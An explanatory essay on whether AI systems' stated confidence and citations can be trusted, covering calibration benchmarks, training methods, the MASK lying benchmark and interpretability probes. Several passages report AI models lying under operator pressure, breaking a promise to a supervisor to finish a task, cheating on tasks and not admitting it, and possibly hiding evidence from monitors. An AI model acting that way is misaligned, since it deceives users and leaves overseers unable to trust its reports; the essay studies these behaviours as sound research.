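Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model, had the worst score, 0.367. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

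The same two models look poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to Scale AI's figures from February 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 45.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%, and Opus 4.6 had 34.4% accuracy and an error of 46%. GPT-5 Pro's error was 49%, and the errors of several weaker models were near 80%.

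Two features of the exam probably inflate these errors. Its makers discarded questions that leading models of the time could already answer, leaving many that such models get wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse also suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect, and a model that is justifiably 95% sure looks overconfident when its correct answer is marked wrong. Still, neither problem is likely to account for an error of 50 points. The top accuracy on Artificial Analysis's list had risen to 55.5% by August 2026, which leaves less room for overconfidence but doesn't show that calibration improved.

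So the same model can be underconfident on one test and badly overconfident on another, which means its calibration can only be judged for a specified set of questions.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) is the most direct recent test. Six leading models answered 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and was right on 94.8% of them. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, Fable 5's confidence in such answers averaged 93.5%, and it was right on 88.9% of them.

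On these questions, when Fable 5 said it was 90% sure, it was right roughly 90% of the time. Its stated confidence was much less reliable in the 80s. With the clean folder, it gave 20 answers with confidence in that range, and only 13 (65%) were right.

The study is small, comes from one author at an AI company, and used a faulty grader that marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A more lenient matcher changed 46 of about 1,470 answers from wrong to right. That is too few to close GPT-5.6 Sol's gap, unless a large share of the 46 were its answers. The grading errors do affect the paper's other headline figure, that 72% of wrong answers in the cluttered folder were given with at least 80% confidence. A provisional regrading lowers this share to about half.

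### How much to make of the Cacioli preprints

Several of the bleakest findings come from one independent researcher, Jon-Paul Cacioli. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), he asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. On average, they stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers, and two of them never went below 50%. Like adviser C's, this confidence has almost no resolution to recover. However, he used only one kind of question and one short prompt for the numeric ratings, and he leaves open the possibility that the models could do better with a different prompt.

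Cacioli's larger study, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), is more encouraging. He collected answers and confidence ratings from 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Opus 4.6. By his own screen, 28 of the 33 models gave usable confidence ratings, but the screen is lenient. Roughly, a model fails if it states 90% or more confidence on at least 95% of its errors, or less than 90% on at least half of its right answers.

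Resolution also varied by subject. It was best on applied and professional questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.750, and worst on formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66. A model can score well above chance overall but no better than chance in one subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall but 0.485 on natural science, though its run was incomplete.

AUROC can rise from one model generation to the next because the new model expresses less confidence in its errors, or because it no longer makes the errors its predecessor was confident about. Cacioli found the first pattern in Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which lowered its average confidence from 89% to 81% on the confident errors it shared with Opus 4.1. He found the second in Google's Gemma 4 31B, which fixed most of its predecessor's confident errors but stated about 91% confidence on the new ones it made. Users of the Gemma model therefore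 see fewer mistakes but get little warning of those that remain.

These are one person's preprints, and they have needed correction. In the first version of the 33-model study, his software had filled in a default for 980 of one model's 1,500 confidence values, and he described the result as a peculiarity of the model. He has withdrawn that claim and published the data. In another paper, he reports that all "seven frontier models" he tested gave invalid confidence, which is hard to reconcile with 28 of 33 passing. I would rely on the finding that small models often state near-constant high confidence, since it fits the 2023 results on older models. I would wait for someone else to replicate the ordering of subjects before relying on it.

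### Unfamiliar questions

The hardest test of an AI's confidence is a question nobody has answered. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It then spent almost three weeks attempting them. The researchers dropped problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model had put its average chance of settling these at 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%.

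The Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. Only one problem had a rating of 90%, and the model failed to solve it.

The ratings still contained information, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the ratings to decide which problem to try first, but not whether to expect a proof.

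The design somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose the problems and kept only those it rated highly. If its ratings contain random error, this selection will favor problems it rated too high by chance. The researchers also asked it to predict whether it would find a proof, which differs from asking how likely a finished answer is to be right. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were nine successes, some of them on related problems.

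On the kiosk-type questions in ConfidenceBench, which look unanswerable, the better models mostly gave 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and were slightly underconfident. But an open conjecture can look like a problem that needs one more step, and Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly and wrongly treated a plausible reduction of the problem as a full proof. A user therefore can't count on low confidence as a warning that a question is beyond the model's knowledge.

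### Why stated confidence runs high

The first stage of training rewards calibration to some extent. Developers score a model on the probability it assigned to the token that came next, using a logarithmic penalty that is proper in the same sense as the Brier score. If a token comes next in 70% of similar contexts, the model scores best by assigning it a probability of 70%.

Developers then usually tune the model on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters like a confident tone and can't check the facts, the training rewards confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The process doesn't check whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

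Michael and colleagues offer this as a possibility, and the evidence for it is incomplete. According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this tuning and less so afterwards. This result fits the explanation, but it covers only one model from 2023 and doesn't show that the raters' preference for confident answers caused the change.

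Another problem is that most tests reward guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in a September 2025 OpenAI paper that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, while admitting ignorance scores 0. A developer who wants to top the rankings will train a model that always guesses.

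OpenAI's accompanying post, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5 thinking mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%, so it ranks lower when the models are scored on accuracy alone.

Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, with one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining. If $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses three points, so a guess with probability $p$ of being correct raises the expected score only if $p-3(1-p)>0$, or $p>0.75$. This corrects the incentive to guess but doesn't require the model to state a probability, so a model that learns when to abstain could still claim 99% confidence in every answer it gives.

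### Training a model to state the right number

Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the stated number into the reward. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$, and then receives

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. For any given answer, the model does best by stating $q=p$. It then expects $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

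With a logarithmic penalty, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence would score $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it is certain is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would score zero.

In experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it without reducing accuracy. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from more than one article, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one. The gain was smaller on kinds of questions the model had not trained on, where a user most needs the model's stated confidence.

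A smaller experiment shows how such training can go wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. In the preregistered version, he kept only the questions the model usually got right, so nearly all the training examples showed high confidence, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

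When he put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model now gave almost no confidence levels other than 5% and 95%. It was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so its stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones but still not calibrated. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. He tried the second version only after seeing the first one fail, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

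Developers can also correct the stated confidence afterwards, without changing the model. Yeh and colleagues do this with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to the observed share of right answers. This correction turns C into A. Because the curve always rises, it keeps the answers in the same order and adds no resolution. It also works only for questions like those used to fit it, so a correction learned on trivia would probably leave the 62% for the open conjectures far too high.

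### How people do on the same test

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good human calibration. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that when forecasters in Chicago gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and the match was similarly close across most of the scale. Forecasters make the same kind of forecast every day, state a number, and soon find out whether it rained.

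Physicians have done far worse in at least one well-known study. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead compared physicians' estimates of the chance of pneumonia with the results of chest X-rays for about 1,500 patients with a cough. When physicians put the chance at nearly 90%, only about one in five patients had pneumonia. This may be caution as much as misjudgement, since a doctor who fears missing a case has a reason to give a high figure, but a patient who took the number literally would still have been misled.

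Practice and teaching somewhat improve people's probability estimates. In a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability improved participants' Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group. The participants had signed up to forecast and saw their scores.

Direct comparisons between people and current models are scarce. The human baseline in ConfidenceBench was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who got 70.5% right with a Brier score of 0.105. Always saying 70.5% would have given a worse score of about 0.21, so the volunteer could tell fairly well which answers were likely to be wrong. The two best models scored about the same as the volunteer, at 0.103, but one person can't represent people in general, let alone doctors or officials.

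The Chicago forecasters were probably better calibrated than the physicians mainly because they got more feedback, and a model can get feedback on thousands of questions before anyone uses it. The physicians in the 1981 study gave numbers because researchers asked for them. Otherwise, they would probably have left no record like the one that revealed GPT-5.6 Sol's 98%.

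## Does an accurate statement of confidence show that an AI is honest?

Calibration and honesty are easy to confuse, partly because AI researchers use the word "honesty" for both. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) calls a model honest about a question if its confidence equals its expected accuracy, the share of its answers that would be right if it were asked many times. A model that would name the capital of Australia correctly eight times in ten should be 80% confident in its answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the more ordinary meaning of honesty, in which lying is saying something you don't believe so that others will believe it.

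An adviser can be honest but badly calibrated, like someone who sincerely says 95% and is right 70% of the time. An adviser can also be well calibrated but dishonest. Ni and colleagues set the confidence before the model answers, so it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. A system that deliberately picked a wrong answer would show the same 80% confidence as one that made an ordinary mistake.

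Their method keeps the confidence almost entirely apart from the answer. They froze the original model and added small trainable parts, one of which reads the model's internal state at the end of the question and outputs a confidence score. These parts first learned to predict how often the model's answers would agree with one another, which requires no answer key, and then learned to correct the score using answers marked right or wrong. With 1,000 marked answers, the method did about 98% as well as with more than 560,000, at least on three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The method is useful and needs few marked answers, but anyone could apply it to a model that lies, so what it measures is better called calibration than honesty.

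### Ten lies in a thousand answers

Suppose an adviser states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. On 990 of them it says what it believes and is right 891 times, which is exactly 90%. On the other ten it knows the right answer and gives a wrong one. Its record is then 891 out of 1,000, or 89.1%. An honest and perfectly calibrated adviser would score that low or lower nearly one time in five by chance, so nobody could detect the lies from the total. If the adviser were slightly underconfident on the 990 and got 900 of them right, its record would be exactly 90%.

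The ten lies could also be the ten answers that matter most, perhaps all about products sold by the company that built the adviser. A tester who suspects this can score the questions about those products separately. If there are 50 of them, including the ten the adviser lies about, it will get about 36 right. An honest adviser who is right 90% of the time would get about 45, and would score 36 or lower less than one time in a thousand.

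Calibration tests can expose an AI's lies if the tester knows where to look. Knowing who built and pays for the system can suggest where to look. The tests don't help if the lies depend on something the tester has not thought of, such as whether the user sounds like an expert.

### Testing whether a model says what it believes

MASK tests for lies directly, by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The testers ask the model a neutral question about the proposition three times, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If the answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. They also give the model a human-written prompt in which a false statement would serve some other aim, for example in a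 press release or a grant proposal. A second model identifies the position each response takes, and the statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief.

"Belief" here means a stable answer, and Ren and colleagues leave open whether models believe things as people do. A model that always gives the same wrong poverty rate is therefore inaccurate but honest. The automated scoring matched hand labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples, so small differences between models don't mean much.

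Among the ten leading models for which the paper lists lie rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o lied on 44.5%, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63.0%. None of the leading models openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases, since models often dodged the question or had no stable belief.

The strongest evidence for measuring honesty separately from accuracy comes from a comparison of 27 models of different sizes. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models came from several companies that trained them differently, so the second correlation doesn't show that size causes lying. But if accuracy tests measured honesty, the two correlations should have had the same sign.

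MASK's definition of lying requires an intention to be believed, and Ren and colleagues build that intention into the scenarios but don't check for it in each response. This matters more for some kinds of example than others. When a user asks for disinformation and the model writes it, the eventual readers may be deceived, but the user is not. An advisee should worry more about a category in which the operator's instructions, which the user doesn't see, give the model a fact and encourage it to say otherwise. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot that a heater has a fault and instruct it to assure customers that there is none. This category makes up 27% of a private set of 500 examples, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard.

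The share of examples in that set on which a model did not lie now ranges from 42.4% to 96.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4, released a few months later, scored 95.3% when allowed to reason first. So developers can apparently train models to resist this kind of pressure, but later models don't always keep the gain. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, gives 95.4% for Mythos Preview but 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often follows operators' instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A user who trusted one version could not have noticed this from the next version's tone.

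A model can also score high without telling the truth. Scale Labs counts evasion and lack of a stable belief as not lying, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. These two categories make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses.

### When exaggeration pays

Under the Brier score from the previous section, an adviser with nothing else at stake does best by stating its true belief. Take a surgeon who believes that an operation has a 60% chance of success. If she says 60%, her expected loss is 0.24, and anything higher costs more:

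| Stated chance | Expected Brier loss | Cost of exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.2425 | 0.0025 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Now suppose that she earns a fee if the patient agrees, and that he will agree only if he hears 90%. She gains by exaggerating if the fee is worth more to her than 0.09 points of Brier loss. The same calculation applies to software whose maker earns more when users accept its advice.

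Small exaggerations are almost free, because the cost grows with the square of the distance from the truth. If an adviser gains $b$ for each unit of confidence it states, it maximizes $bq-(q-p)^2$ by stating

$$q=p+\frac{b}{2}$$

With $b=0.2$, an AI that is 60% confident states 70%. Doubling the penalty halves the exaggeration, so the AI states 65%, but no finite penalty removes the exaggeration completely.

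Regular exaggeration is much easier to catch than ten lies in a thousand. If an adviser gains 0.09 by saying 90%, it will say 90% whenever its belief lies between 60% and 90%. If its beliefs are spread evenly over that range, only about 75% of those answers will be right, and an ordinary calibration test would show this.

When nobody checks stated confidence against outcomes, an adviser faces no penalty for misstating it. Typing "95%" takes no more effort than typing "60%", and a precise figure such as 87% can be as uninformative as "fairly sure". Economists call such statements cheap talk. In a standard model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the listener knows that the speaker has an interest and discounts the speaker's claims accordingly. If the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the adviser wants the client's estimate to be 0.1 too high, the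 most the adviser can credibly convey is whether the truth lies above or below 0.3. An adviser who wants the estimate to be 0.25 too high can credibly convey nothing. The model assumes that both sides reason perfectly, which patients and chatbots do not, but it explains why precise figures from a biased adviser deserve so little weight.

A language model earns no fee, but its training reward plays the same role. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues proposed, a model scores best by stating its actual confidence, but developers train a model on many things at once. If another part of the training rewards answers that please users, the combined reward contains a $b$ that nobody intended.

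An experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI suggests that what a model has learned about its scoring can greatly affect whether it is honest. According to *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, the researchers made two copies of a late training version of OpenAI's o3 and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a company whose leaders value honesty but whose automated grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying. The other described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish a programming task. The copy trained on the first set broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. The experiment tested promises in a single model, so the result may not extend to stated confidence or to other models. But if stated confidence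 works in the same way, a model that reports its confidence honestly under one scoring scheme may stop when it learns of another.

### What goes on inside the model

If honesty means saying what one believes, it would help to find the belief inside the model and compare it with the statement. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tried this on three families of small open models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They trained a probe, a simple weighted sum of these numbers, to predict how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts. In one model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

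Each probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes it stayed below 0.04. The activations contained information about accuracy, but the model's stated confidence apparently followed a different direction. The two matched less well when the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in one go. The cosine, computed by a slightly different method, reached −0.63 at one layer, compared with a high of +0.26 at another layer when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem.

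The near-zero cosine shows that the two signals are distinct, but it doesn't by itself show how badly one tracks the other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are also nearly perpendicular. And readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together if the activations tend to change along both at once.

When Miao and Ungar added the confidence direction to the activations of Mistral-7B, its average stated confidence on maths questions rose from 65% to 99%, and when they subtracted it the average fell to 23%. The model was only rating its confidence in these runs, so whoever controls a model's internals can apparently set its stated confidence without improving its maths. Miao and Ungar also steered the stated confidence towards the first probe's reading, which cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

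Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it or has already evaluated its answer while answering. They showed Google's Gemma 3 27B a question with the answer it had given earlier, then asked for its confidence. When they replaced the activations at the line break right after the answer with those from an answer the model was unsure of, its stated confidence fell, though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. That line break comes before the end of the prompt, where the model had to produce its rating.

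The researchers conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it later. The stored signal predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone, so the stated confidence reflected more than how fluently the model produced the answer. Disrupting the signal only partly disrupted the stated confidence, so other processes in the model may also contribute to it. All the researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma, but they found similar results in two models from other companies.

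The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Miao and Ungar derived their confidence probe from models that rated themselves without answering, while Kumaran and colleagues had the model rate an answer it could see. A real self-evaluation can also be a poor one. Gemma's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.71). If the model evaluated its answers badly but reported that evaluation correctly, it was honest but somewhat inaccurate.

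A third study shows how hard it is to say what a model's inner confidence is. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how decisive the wording was at each step of a model's written reasoning. They then compared this with three estimates of internal confidence. The first used the model's internal states, the second its token probabilities, and the third the share of ten resampled continuations that were consistent with the step. Here are three of their results, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a competition maths test (AIME) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):

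| Model and test | Accuracy | Decisive wording | Internal states | Token probabilities | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

On the maths test, DeepSeek's wording was too confident according to two of the three estimates of its internal confidence and too modest according to the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ's wording expressed less confidence than all three estimates, but still far more than its results justified, since it got only 11% of the questions right.

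These figures average over steps of reasoning, so they are not probabilities that the final answer is right. The level of the token-probability estimate also depends on a scaling constant that the researchers chose. Gani and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from any single estimate. Without an agreed measure of a model's actual confidence, nobody can yet show that the confidence it states is different.

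### Dishonesty or a poor readout

Miao and Ungar describe the gap as a failure to read out information that the model already has. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" similarly fails to show how much fuel is in the tank, but it isn't lying. One could object that the model's errors are suspicious, because stated confidence mostly errs in the direction that training on users' ratings may reward.

There is some evidence for this. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45 to 52% on four sets of questions. The version tuned to follow instructions stated 88%, though perhaps not on the same questions. But the researchers found the near-zero cosine in a base model, so tuning on users' ratings can't have created the separation. Tuning may have raised stated confidence that was already unreliable.

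We can separate the two explanations by asking a model the same questions while changing what it would gain by overclaiming. If the gap between its internal and stated confidence stays the same, the readout is bad. If the gap is wider when a confident answer would win approval, the model is doing what a dishonest adviser does, however we describe its inner life. MASK applies this test to plain assertions, and many models fail it. Neither Miao and Ungar nor Kumaran and colleagues applied it to stated confidence, so a poor readout is the more cautious explanation there.

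The distinction makes no difference to a user who has just acted on a false 95%, but it matters a lot to the developer. If a model simply reports its confidence poorly, the developer can correct it once on ordinary questions and expect the correction to carry over to similar ones. That correction won't hold for a model whose numbers shift with the incentive, because the incentive is different when a sale depends on the answer.

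### What an honest probability leaves out

Suppose a financial adviser says there is a 90% chance that a fund will beat inflation over ten years. She believes it, and her record shows that such claims come true 90% of the time. She doesn't mention a cheaper fund that holds the same shares. She hasn't lied, and a calibration test wouldn't penalize her, because it covers only the claims she chose to make. MASK would miss the omission too. A reply in the discussion of the LessWrong post on *The MASK Benchmark* concedes that the scoring treats lies of omission as evasion, even though they still manipulate what the user believes. A partial remedy is to take the choice of questions away from the adviser. If every adviser must say whether a cheaper equivalent exists, an adviser can hide one only by refusing to answer or lying.

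Some questions never get an answer against which an adviser's confidence can be scored. Once a patient has had an operation, for example, nobody can find out whether she would have recovered without it. Such counterfactuals are common in medicine and government, where the case for a decision usually rests on what would have happened otherwise. Without an outcome, there is no Brier score, so an adviser can keep claiming 95% confidence and nobody can check whether that figure is accurate.

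Comparing an AI's statements can reveal misreported confidence even when a question can't be resolved. If a system tells a sceptical user that the chance is 60% and an eager user that it is 90%, given the same facts, at least one statement misreports its estimate. Testers can ask a model the same unresolvable question under many different pressures in an afternoon.

Another approach uses other people's answers in place of the missing outcome. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Under his assumptions, honesty is each person's best strategy if the others are honest. But the method needs many people who form their views separately, and a thousand copies of one model are closer to a single respondent.

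It is often unclear what a probability means when it is attached to a value judgement. If a system is "90% sure" that a hospital should give the last bed to the younger patient, it might be predicting what most people would say or what this user would conclude after reflection, or expressing how strongly it favours one side. If there are moral facts, as some philosophers think, the number could be an ordinary probability of being right, but there would still be no agreed answers to check it against. Ren and colleagues excluded subjective or widely disputed propositions from MASK, so its scores don't measure honesty on such questions.

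Most practical advice mixes probabilities with value judgments. An AI that is "90% sure you should have the operation" has combined the chances of various outcomes with a view about how bad they are. It could instead give the probabilities separately, for example an 80% chance that the operation ends the pain and a 5% chance of a serious complication. If ending the pain would do the patient $v$ of good and the complication would do her $L$ of harm, the operation is worth having on average when $0.8v>0.05L$, or $L<16v$. The patient can then judge for herself whether the complication would be more than 16 times as bad as the pain relief would be good, and testers can score the AI's two probabilities.

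### Public records of conduct

A public, scored record discourages false statements of confidence, because a system with a bad record loses users. To test honesty as well as accuracy, an outsider has to log the answers before the outcomes are known and include questions on which the developer has something to gain. A developer that picks which answers count can make the record look better than it should. The record also has to cover a single version of the system, as Mythos 5.1's slip under pressure shows.

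Organisations have begun to publish records of how models behave when they could gain by cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also helped to build MASK. CheatBench gives Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of cheating on a task and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models are at 75% and Grok is at 78%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that on a separate tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 exploited the scoring in 4.1% of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

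The two trackers report different rates, but both show Opus 5.5 cheating far less than the Grok and Gemini models. Because the tests come from different organisations, this is some evidence that the difference is real. However, both trackers measure cheating on tasks. A model that fakes its work may be more likely to fake its confidence, but its cheating score doesn't measure how well calibrated it is.

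It is harder to tell whether publishing scores makes models more honest. The best MASK score among the models listed in the 2025 paper was about 73%, and the best is now above 96%. The rise could mean that developers responded to the published results, or that they trained on examples similar to the test's, 1,000 of which are public. The leaderboard's private questions protect against memorized answers, but they come from the same writers and cover the same six kinds of scenario as the public ones.

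### Training models to report their own misconduct

A public record covers only what testers find, so another idea is to have the model report the rest. In December 2025 OpenAI described training a model to write a "confession" after its answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions and where it had cut corners. The confession earns a reward only for honesty and doesn't change the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task loses no reward by admitting it. In the terms used above, this attempts to set $b$ to zero for one part of the output.

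Untrained models already do this to some extent once they are no longer under pressure to lie. After GPT-4o gave its MASK answers, Ren and colleagues took it out of the role that had encouraged lying and asked it about what it had said. Its reports of whether it had lied agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasions. That figure is less impressive because GPT-4o lied so often. If it evaded or lacked a belief on 25 to 35% of examples, as Scale Labs reports for models in general, then always answering "I lied" would have agreed with the labels in about 59 to 68% of cases.

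Models are less likely to admit misconduct in agentic work, where they carry out a task themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A user who relied on asking the models whether they had done the work properly would have learned little from most of them.

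Training could close this gap, but to reward honest confessions, the developer needs a way to tell whether a confession is honest. The model learns to confess cheating that the grader can detect. But when the grader misses the cheating, a false "I followed all the instructions" earns full reward, so training may teach the model to confess only what it would be caught for anyway. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on both MASK and CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may already be inadvertently teaching models to hide evidence of their actions from monitors.

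Whether a model's confessions deserve trust therefore depends on how often it admits misconduct that the training grader could not have seen. Researchers can estimate this with tasks where they know what the model did from evidence the grader lacks. A high rate of admission on these tasks, unlike a high rate on the training tasks, would give a user some reason to believe a report of no misconduct.

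## What do an AI's cited sources prove?

A cited source is easier to check than a stated probability, because anyone can open the document without relying on the system that cited it. But there are several things to check. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a drug prevents migraines and cites a clinical trial:

- **Existence:** is there such a trial?
- **Support:** does the trial report what the chatbot says it does?
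- **Use:** did the trial affect the answer, or would the chatbot have said the same without it?
- **Selection:** does the trial fairly represent the evidence, or did other trials find no benefit?

The patient can check existence with a quick search, and she can check support by reading the trial if she understands such reports. She can't check use or selection from the citation, because use depends on what happened inside the system and selection depends on documents that don't appear in the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, adds that a source that exists and supports the claim may still be inadequate for the user's purpose, for instance because it is out of date or covers a different population. It observes that the usual display of citations often establishes only existence, and not always reliably.

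### How a citation gets into an answer

A language model without a search tool writes references as it writes everything else, by continuing text, so it can produce a plausible author, journal and year whether or not the article exists. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models without search tools on ten topics in neurocritical care, using one plain prompt. The rate of invented references seemed to vary by topic, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because a single expert chose the topics. If the variation is real, a model's average rate is a poor guide to how often it invents references on a particular topic.

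Many systems now look documents up before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual set-up. The system divides its source texts into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. It then retrieves the passages closest to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval makes the system less likely to cite a document that doesn't exist, since it can link to one it has retrieved, but the model can still misreport what the document says.

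The order of the steps matters too. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish three designs:

1. The model answers from memory, and the system then searches for documents that fit the answer.
2. The model reads retrieved documents and answers without citations, and a second search adds them.
3. The model reads the documents and writes an answer that includes its citations.

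In designs 1 and 2, the system chooses the citation after the model has answered, so the citation cannot show how the model reached that answer. In design 3, the citation might show this, but nothing guarantees that it does.

### Precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is, roughly, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here is an invented answer about housing support, with four statements and four cited pages:

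| Statement | Cited pages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants with savings above the limit cannot claim | A | A fully supports it |
| Claims take two weeks, and payments are monthly | B, C | B supports the first half, C the second |
| Late claims need a doctor's letter | D | None |
| Students cannot claim | None | None |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the four cited pages, A, B and C, count towards precision, so precision is 75%. B and C each support only half of their statement, but they count because together they support all of it.

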